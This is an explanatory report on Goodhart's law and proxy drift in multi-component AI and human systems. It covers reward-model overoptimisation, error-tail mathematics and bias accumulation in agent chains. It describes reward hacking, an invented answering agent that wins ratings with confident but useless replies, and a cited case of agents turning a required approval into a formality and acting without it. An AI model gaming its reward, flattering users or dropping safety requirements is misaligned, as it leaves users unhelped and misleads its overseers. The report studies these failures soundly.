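# Goodhart-style proxy drift in systems built from many optimising components

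## Goals, proxies and systems made of optimising parts

In proxy drift, a system with several parts moves steadily away from its designers' goal because each part works to raise a score that only stands in for that goal. The parts can be people, departments, computer programs or AI models. The idea combines two older observations. Social scientists noticed in the 1970s that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it, and engineers who study accidents know that a system can fail even when every part does its job.

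In this report, the *goal* is what the designers of the whole system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the boat-racing game CoastRunners as its standard illustration. The goal was to finish the race, and the proxy was a score for reaching checkpoints. The program that played the game learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, and never finished. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly somebody optimises the proxy, measured for example by how many candidates a selection compares or how far training moves a model. An employer who hires the applicant with the best test score applies much more pressure when choosing from ten thousand applicants than when choosing from two.

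### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to adopt targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) that had so far had the steadiest relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a blog about central banking. He writes that the oil shock and a property bust could explain some of the breakdown, but that it seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

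At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says he based it on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis.

Most people now know the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the spread of performance audits in British universities. *Goodhart's law* quotes her version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Neither says that the goal itself must suffer. For example, a school that drills its pupils for an exam may leave them knowing as much as before, while its exam results become a poorer guide to what they know.

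Later writers have tried to find one mechanism behind the many examples. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) compared cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology. They argue that whenever selection or incentives rest on an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial, so a proxy can get worse as a measure and still do more good than having no measure at all.

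### Four variants

Goodhart's remark does not explain the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four reasons for it. In their set-up, a "regulator" has a goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, so it accepts only states of the world in which *M* reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and finds that they are less able than it expected from their height.

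Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising a proxy pushes the system into conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, fast service usually indicates a well-run restaurant, but the restaurant with the fastest service in town may be fast because it has no customers.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the proxy but the goal does not improve, either because the proxy did not cause the goal or because the intervention broke the link between them. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

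Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals makes the proxy a bad one. The usual example is a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as only supposedly historical.

The causal variant can arise in AI training, where the proxy is often a second model trained to estimate how good an answer is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers are better and also tend to be longer. The second model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by its scores yields answers that are longer but no better.

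The remedies differ by variant. Better statistics help against the regressional kind but do little against the causal kind, which can affect even a regulator who understands the system perfectly. For example, a developer with an accurate map of wind speeds can build so many windmills in one place that the map is no longer accurate. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rough order in which the effects appear as optimisation pressure rises, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. If they are right, a proxy's success under light pressure is little evidence that it will hold up under heavy pressure. The outcome also depends heavily on how the proxy's error is distributed, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically.

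### Components, chains and coupling

Most of this theory is about one optimiser and one proxy, but large systems have many of both. A *component* is a part of a system that chooses its outputs or settings to raise some score, called its *local objective*. A component may be an AI model, an automatically tuned program or a sales department with a quarterly target. The *composite* is the whole system, made of the components and the links between them. Its designers may also score its overall output using a *global measure*, such as yearly profit. This measure too is a proxy for the goal.

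Each component needs an objective that is narrower than the full goal but still serves it, because giving every component the full goal would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that builds houses and hands part of the job to a sub-agent. A sub-agent that cares only about stairs may build splendid stairs that ruin the house, but one that cares about the whole house would have to repeat the first agent's work, so delegating would save no effort.

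What can go wrong depends partly on how the components are connected. In a *chain*, each component passes its output or its standard to the next, so an unchecked error can travel all the way down. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a collection of 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks for building groups of AI agents. The collection groups failures into 14 types under three headings: the design of the system, misalignment between the agents, and the checking of the finished task. A language model labelled the failures, so the labels deserve some caution. The records clearly show that things go wrong at handoffs between agents, but they don't show that optimisation caused the failures.

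Components are *coupled* when one component's actions change the data, scores or conditions of another. For example, a program that predicts which customers will buy changes whom the sales staff call, and so changes the data on which its next version will train. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that coupling can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking the components cannot replace checking the system. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes the same point with a prediction market, which is meant to pool information. AI agents trading there may all follow the early signals and drown out minority views, even though each agent is competent at its own task. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists five ways in which several optimisers can spoil one another's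 results. Some involve an opponent who exploits a victim, but others, such as accidental steering, can happen without hostile intent.

### An invented helpdesk

In this invented example, a software company runs a helpdesk with the goal of solving customers' problems. A router sends each incoming ticket either to a human engineer or to an automatic answering agent, a language model that writes replies. The company scores the router on keeping the queue short and the answering agent on its average customer rating, from one to five stars. Once a month, a retraining job updates both components, using tickets marked resolved as examples of good work. The system marks a ticket resolved when the customer confirms the fix or has not written for seven days.

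Most customers have easy problems, such as a lost password. Some have hard ones, such as a database that now and then loses a record. The trouble develops as follows:

1. Engineers need days for a hard ticket, and the queue grows while they work. The router scores better when it sends hard tickets to the answering agent.
2. The answering agent cannot repair a database. Customers rate a reply before they have tried the advice in it, however, and a warm, confident reply earns more stars than an admission that the case needs an engineer. Training on ratings therefore favours warm, confident replies.
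3. The customer tries the advice, fails, writes again, receives another friendly reply and after a few rounds gives up. Seven days later the system marks the ticket resolved.
4. The retraining job treats this exchange as a success. Next month's router and answering agent handle more of the hard tickets in the same way.
5. Some of the customers with hard problems cancel their contracts. Fewer hard tickets arrive, the queue shrinks, and the average rating goes up.

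Suppose 800 customers with easy problems give 4.6 stars on average and 200 customers with hard problems give 3.0. The overall average is 4.28. If half of the customers with hard problems leave, the average rises to 4.42, even though the remaining customers are no happier.

The helpdesk now drives away the customers who need it most. The company gave no component that task, and no component has a record of cancelled contracts. Anyone who looked only at the local scores would conclude the service had improved.

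The three components are connected in both ways. They form a chain from router to answering agent to retraining job, and they are coupled, since the router's choices determine who rates the answering agent and the agent's replies determine which tickets the retraining job will learn from. Several of the Goodhart variants also appear. A short queue is normally a good sign, but not when it is short because people have stopped writing, which is the extremal variant. The "resolved" mark shows the causal variant, because customers usually go silent after their problem is solved, but wearing them down until they go silent doesn't solve it.

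### Dilution, drift and as-if objectives

Accounts of such failures often don't distinguish between three claims: that the system as a whole does worse on the goal, that it moves in a consistent direction, and that it pursues something. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

*Dilution* is a loss of connection with the goal, in no particular direction. To test for it, the company could phone a random sample of customers whose tickets are marked "resolved" and ask whether the problem has gone away. If a smaller share said yes than a year earlier, that would establish dilution, whichever customers were dissatisfied. For example, if a fault made the router send tickets to the wrong place at random, customers with easy and hard problems would suffer alike, and the result would be dilution alone.

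*Proxy drift*, defined more strictly, is a systematic movement of the composite's behaviour away from the goal, in a consistent direction, caused by optimising local proxies. The company cannot establish this with one telephone survey. It would need a series of surveys in which the harm fell on the same customers month after month. It would also need to rule out other causes, because customers with hard problems might be leaving for a rival with a better database. It could test this by running a second helpdesk with the retraining job switched off. If customers with hard problems left just as fast there, retraining could not be the explanation.

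An *as-if objective* is a function that the composite's behaviour maximises although nobody gave it to any component. For example, the helpdesk might be said to act as if it wanted to be rid of customers with hard problems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that one can describe every system with outputs as if it were directed at a goal. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give the extreme case of a goal that values all outcomes equally, which fits any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing.

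A more demanding test, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

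One way to apply the test to the helpdesk is to suppose that customers with hard problems became more patient, so that useless replies no longer drove them away but long forms still did. If the helpdesk switched to long forms after a few rounds of retraining, the as-if description would have predicted the switch. If it kept sending the same replies, the departures were a by-product and the helpdesk resembles the rock. The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat does not adapt when its heater starts to cool the room, but a thermostat together with its designers does. Likewise, a helpdesk without its retraining job cannot adapt.

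*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the emergence of dangerous group-level goals among the risks of multi-agent systems, but a system's as-if objective, the one it behaves as though it were pursuing, can also be what its designers wanted. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss the actor-critic, a common design for learning programs in which one part chooses actions that the second part rates highly, and the second part tries only to predict rewards accurately. The whole system behaves as though it maximises the reward, although neither part has that objective.

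Some researchers doubt that there is an objective answer to whether a system has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attributing it to a system only describes how well a formal model fits that system. A company that took this view could stop asking what its helpdesk was pursuing, but it would still have to explain why the same customers kept leaving.

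## What optimisation does to a single proxy

The simplest case is a single component that optimises one proxy increasingly hard while nothing else changes. Even then, strong optimisation can be harmless or ruinous, depending mostly on the kind of error in the proxy.

### A model with one error term

El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a simple model of this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They imagine a large set of candidates, which could be job applicants, research papers or drafts of a reply. As in Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up, each has a hidden value on the goal, *G*, and an observable one on the measure, *M*. The difference between them is the discrepancy ξ (the Greek letter xi):

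*M* = *G* + ξ

A positive ξ therefore means that the measure overrates the candidate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* defines ξ as measure minus goal, and the theorems in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the equivalent equation *M* = *G* + ξ. However, the latter paper introduces its extension of the model with *G* = *M* + ξ, which would reverse the meaning of the sign.

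Optimisation again means keeping only the candidates whose measure exceeds a threshold *m*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that *G* and ξ are independent, so a candidate's real quality can't be used to predict the error in its measure.

People who choose a proxy usually check how well it correlates with the goal in an ordinary sample. In the model this correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy ξ divided by the variance of the goal. But it is a poor guide to how well the proxy tracks the goal among the highest scores. That depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger.

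The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. If *G* and ξ both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected goal of a candidate with score *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(ξ))

A fixed share of every gain in the measure is real, and the rest is error. The correlation among the surviving candidates shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the measure stays informative as long as the fraction kept is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about four candidates in a million when ε = 0.2.

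Exponentially distributed errors are a borderline case. If the goal has an upper limit and the threshold is above it, raising the threshold further selects only for larger errors, so the average value of the goal does not change.

Heavy-tailed, power-law errors can make the average goal value fall as the selection threshold rises. Suppose *G* lies between 0 and 1, and the density of errors of size *x* falls as *x* to the power −β. To pass a high threshold *m*, a candidate with goal value *g* needs an error of at least *m* − *g*, and candidates that pass overshoot the threshold by (*m* − *g*)/(β − 2) on average. With β = 4 and a threshold of 3, the worst candidates overshoot by 1.5 and the best by 1. The worst survivors therefore tend to have the highest scores, and raising the threshold removes the better ones first. As the threshold rises, the average goal value rises at first, then drops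 back to its level before any selection.

In this setting, the goal value starts to fall when the fraction kept drops below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal. That threshold is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply only to a bounded goal. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the fall can come much later, or never if the goal's tail is the heavier one.

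### Choosing the best of N drafts

Suppose the helpdesk's answering agent writes *N* drafts of each reply and a scoring program picks the draft with the highest score. The real helpfulness of the drafts is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In the thin-tailed version, the scoring error follows the same distribution as real helpfulness. The score then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, and half of its variance is error. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Half of that, 1.77, is real helpfulness.

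In the heavy-tailed version, the same errors occur, but one draft in a thousand also triggers a fault that adds at least 100 points. The bonus sizes follow a power law, which makes them vary so widely that the largest bonus almost always decides the winner. The fault is unrelated to helpfulness, so drafts that win because of it have the same average helpfulness as ordinary drafts, which is 0. The expected helpfulness is therefore the thin-tailed figure multiplied by 0.999 to the power *N*, the chance that no draft triggers the fault.

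| Drafts compared | Winning score, thin tail | Real helpfulness, thin tail | Chance of no fault | Real helpfulness, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 90.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 36.8% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

With thin tails, the score predicts twice the actual improvement, but comparing more drafts never hurts. With heavy tails, comparing more drafts helps up to somewhat more than 100, but going further eventually reverses all the gains. A tester who examined 50 drafts would find no fault 95% of the time and would then think the two scoring programs equally good.

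*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value among the survivors returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value grows without bound.

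### None, benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the outcomes into four cases according to what happens to the goal as the threshold rises:

| Case | What happens under rising pressure | Tails that typically produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative and the average goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, thin-tailed error |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum | Both thin |
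| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Thin-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Thin-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal |

If both tails are heavy and the error is independent, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The labels "heavy" and "thin" are only a rough guide, because an exponential tail counts as thin but the plateau with exponential errors is still a weak case.

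The two papers also define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called a case "strong" when measure and goal became negatively correlated among the survivors. Their power-law example is strong by that definition but weak by the newer one, because the goal falls back to its starting average but no lower.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. With normal distributions, this changes the amount of progress but not which case applies, provided the goal varies more than the error. Each extra point on the measure eventually brings (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points on the goal, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, independent errors give 0.8. If good candidates tend to score too high (*c* = 0.25), the figure is 0.71, and if they tend to score too low (*c* =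 −0.25), it is 1.

Dependence matters much more when the tail is heavy. In their second example, the goal cannot go below zero, and the largest errors fall mainly on candidates with the lowest goal values. This could happen in hiring if the least qualified applicants exaggerate the most. The average goal among the survivors then falls to zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. A warning about heavy tails therefore also needs to specify which candidates have the large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the goal has no lower limit and the errors have the heaviest tail for the worst candidates. The expected goal then falls without bound, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

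They suspect that feedback between a program and its users produces heavy tails in practice. They simulated a recommendation program whose users came to prefer whatever they had already seen, and a test that underestimated this habit. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the test score and the users' real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score reached a satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They call this evidence suggestive rather than compelling because the simulation is so simple.

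### The curve for reward models

In AI training the proxy is often a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this proxy fails in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

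They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. For both methods they measured the distance from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score *R*:

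Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula for this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gain began to shrink.

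Independent errors with thin tails cannot produce the peak, because the goal would then keep rising with the proxy. The researchers attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers that are unlike those in the proxy's training data and that the proxy scores less accurately.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on preference data in one step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

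Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. In their model the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pD*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *D* the number of comparisons in the preference data and *p* the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so optimising beyond a divergence of about log(*pD*) cannot help and may do harm. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

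They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the best achievable gold score followed the square root of log *D* (R² = 0.992), though plain log *D* fitted almost as well (0.990). Under either fit, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, so it does not show whether the same rule holds when training changes the model.

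In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A larger gold judge rated the results. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the writer with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 (on the Elo scale used in chess). Even a single judge could become worse at training writers as its accuracy improved, and one version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

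The comparison between the two kinds of judge is weak because the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may share the biases of the judges that did well. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only side won 42, which is close to chance. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results. The safer conclusion, which earlier studies also reached, is that accuracy on a fixed test does not show how well a proxy will hold up under optimisation. More optimisation pressure sometimes helped. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the constraint keeping the trained model close to the starting model, the gold rating rose across the whole range they tried.

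A common remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as training proceeds, but this helps only partly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. The 2022 formulas suggest the same. With *k* rounds, the extra gain is proportional to log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

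The other remedy is a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty may give no protection when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output whose reward is enormously too high. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its divergence stays close to zero.

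Tests of two open reward models showed mostly thin tails, for example in the scores of 16,000 outputs from a chat model. If that is typical, the peaks in the measured curves probably come from errors that depend on the kind of answer, rather than from rare, random large errors. But these were small models from 2024 or earlier, and thin-tailed scores only suggest thin-tailed errors.

### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

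It is hard to trace exactly where optimisation goes wrong in a large language model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied environments small enough to make this possible, such as grids on which an agent walks towards a target.

They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so each reward corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the goal's arrow is θ.

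Training on the proxy first moves the point straight along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the goal if θ is less than 90°. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it in a direction that still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90° from the goal's arrow, the goal falls while the proxy rises. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's arrow, so a fall becomes more likely as training goes on. The limits on what the agent can do are enough to make the goal peak and then fall, even without random error.

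In 19.3% of 30,400 runs with various environments and rewards, performance on the goal rose at first and then fell. This percentage depends on the environments the researchers chose, so it does not apply to other systems.

The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. A designer who is confident that the angle is at most θ should stop as soon as the next step would satisfy

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

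Dividing the left side by the length of the proxy's arrow gives the cosine of the angle between the step and that arrow. Once this cosine is below sin θ, the step points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's arrow. A goal whose arrow lies θ from the proxy's, on the side opposite the step, would then be more than 90° from the step, so the step would lower it. With θ = 30°, training should stop when the proxy gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it would along its own arrow.

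The rule prevented the fall in every run, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops optimisation as soon as performance on any goal within the angle θ might drop, even if performance on the actual goal would have kept improving. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the designer thought.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, because its goal has no formal definition and the tail of ξ is therefore unknown. This is convincing when nobody can check the goal at all, but a designer often can with some effort, as the software company could by phoning its customers. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using such effortful checks, including expert judgement, to estimate θ.

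### Pressure, tail and bias in each link

Optimisation pressure can differ greatly between the components of a composite system, and it is hard to measure on a common scale. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against using divergence to compare methods. If the helpdesk trained its router with reinforcement learning while its answering agent picked the best of several drafts, equal divergences would not mean equal pressure. The company would have to track the goal separately for each component as it increased the pressure on that component.

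A test for rare, large errors in each proxy needs to cover about as many outputs as the component will choose from. In the example of the faulty scoring program, the company would need to examine about 3,000 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The test should also include outputs from the optimised component, because a reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and fail on the ones that training produces.

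The direction of the bias determines whether a link contributes to dilution or to drift. If the errors are independent of everything else about a draft, some of the selection effort goes to picking lucky scores, and the winning drafts are less helpful than their scores suggest but have no other fault in common. If the scoring program overrates confident replies, every round of selection makes the replies more confident. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the writer at its peak began with the same line. A company can look for such a bias by comparing the drafts its scoring program picks with those it rejects and noting any differences besides the score. The next component in the chain receives only the picked drafts.

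## Chains, where each component works to a proxy set by the one before

In a large organisation, most people work towards a target that someone else derived from another target. John and colleagues give the example of a corporation whose managers want profit, so they ask the sales department to raise revenue. The department then asks its staff to make more phone calls. The proxy at each level becomes the goal of the level below. A salesperson who keeps every call short to fit in more of them does what the department asked but sells less.

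Chains of AI models have the same structure. A developer may train one model to imitate another, or an agent may act on a summary that another agent wrote. Every link adds some error, and even a slight bias accumulates if the links share it.

### Independent errors

Suppose the goal *G* and a series of proxies *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each proxy depends only on the one before:

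*M*ₖ = ρₖ*M*ₖ₋₁ + √(1 − ρₖ²) × *e*ₖ, where *M*₀ = *G*

Here ρₖ is the correlation between neighbouring proxies and *e*ₖ is independent noise. The correlation between *G* and *M*₂ is the average of their product. Because *e*₂ is independent of *G*, it contributes nothing to that average, which leaves ρ₂ times the correlation between *G* and *M*₁, or ρ₁ρ₂. Repeating this step shows that the correlations multiply along the whole chain.

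With five links, each with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between the last proxy and the goal is therefore 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A candidate who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the last proxy can be expected to be 1.80 above average on the goal after one link, 1.18 after five and 0.70 after ten. A designer who tested each link separately would miss this loss, because each proxy correlates well with the one before it.

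This is dilution only. The expected gain shrinks towards zero, but it can't become negative while every correlation is positive. (A link with heavy-tailed errors can do more damage than this.)

The result depends on the assumption that each proxy is linked to the goal only through the one before. Without that assumption, two links with correlations of 0.9 can give an overall correlation anywhere between 0.62 and 1. It is 1 when the second link's error exactly cancels the first's, and 0.62 when the second error magnifies the first. With two links at 0.7, the range extends down to −0.02, so the final proxy can be uncorrelated with the goal even though both links are fairly strong.

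### Control loss in hierarchies

Economists have long used a similar model for human organisations. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson asked why firms do not grow without limit. He assumed that every manager has *s* subordinates and that only a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the manager's aims. A firm with *n* levels then produces

*Q* = θ(α*s*)ⁿ⁻¹

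where θ is the output of one worker at the bottom whose work serves the firm's aims completely. With α = 0.9 and five levels, instructions pass down four times, so about 66% of the work at the bottom serves the aims at the top. Another level multiplies the number of workers by *s* but output only by α*s*, and the firm must also pay the extra managers. Beyond some size, a further level costs more than it brings in.

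*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents that delegate to one another. If each handover loses a share ε of the user's remaining intent, *k* handovers lose 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ of the original. A loss of 3% per handover comes to 14.1% after five handovers and 26.3% after ten. The book recommends giving no agent wider authority than the agent that delegated to it. This limits the damage the last agent can do but does not restore the lost intent.

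The main objection to Williamson's model is that it assumes α instead of explaining it. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz explicitly modelled how workers are supervised in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978). They showed that loss of control limits a firm's size under some methods of checking but not others. A firm can also raise α through better pay or closer monitoring, although monitoring has costs and the monitors may have their own aims.

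The model also leaves out the effects of work that does not serve the manager. In a real firm, this lost work may serve something else, such as a larger budget for the department. If people at every level want a larger budget, the lost work at each level serves the same goal, and multiplying fractions no longer describes what happens.

### A shared bias

In a simple model of how such losses accumulate, each agent in a chain rewrites a customer reply before passing it on. The variable *x* measures how much more confident the reply sounds than the evidence justifies. Each rewrite changes *x* by a bias *b*, the same at every link, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ.

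After *n* links the biases have added up to *nb*. For the noise, it is the variances that add up, so its standard deviation is only σ√*n*. The bias is larger than the noise once *nb* > σ√*n*, that is, once

*n* > (σ/*b*)²

With *b* = 0.2 and σ = 1, the accumulated bias and the noise both reach 5 at 25 links. At 100 links, the bias is 20 and the noise is 10.

Optimisation can produce such a bias from a very weak preference. Suppose each agent writes ten drafts, with confidence varying around that of the text it received, and a scoring program picks one. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. If confidence has a correlation of only 0.13 with the score, the chosen draft is on average 0.13 × 1.54 = 0.2 standard deviations more confident than the text the agent received, so *b* is 0.2. With 100 drafts per agent, *b* would rise to 0.33, and the bias would overtake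 the noise after about ten links instead of 25. Drift therefore becomes visible sooner when each link optimises harder, even with the same scoring program.

The threshold of 25 links applies to a single run. A designer who can compare many runs can detect the bias after fewer links, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Over 400 runs, the noise in the average after the first link is 0.05, a quarter of the bias. Averaging only helps if the designer measures the right property.

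*EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents doing company work, found that the agent dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty in 137 of 146 summaries (93.8%) at the first handover. Changes to the scope of the task affected at most 3.3% of the texts at any handover. A test that checked only whether the agents were still working on the right task would have missed nearly all of these changes.

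*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes the same kind of loss in safety requirements. In its example, a reviewing agent reports that a message lacks approval. The handover note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the message. A check that only searched the note for the word "approval" would not detect this change.

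Both studies show errors in a consistent direction, but neither shows that optimisation within the chain caused them. Language models may just tend to write summaries that are tidier and more definite than their sources support. Under the definition used here, that would be a shared bias but not yet proxy drift.

### Correction along the way

The derivations so far assume that a link knows only what the previous one passed on. Often a later link can also consult the original request or evidence of its own. Suppose each link removes a fraction λ of the displacement it inherits before adding its own bias and noise:

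*x*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*x*ₖ + *b* + noise

The accumulated bias then stops growing at *b*/λ, where each correction removes as much bias as the link adds. The following table uses the same values as before, *b* = 0.2 and σ = 1, with λ = 0.25 for the corrected chain.

| Links | Bias, uncorrected | Noise, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
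| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.80 | 1.51 |

In the corrected chain the bias never overtakes the noise. This requires only a weak correction, with λ above 2*b*²/(σ² + *b*²), which is about 8% here. The argument for drift in long chains is therefore fragile, because it holds only if links pass on nearly all of what they inherit.

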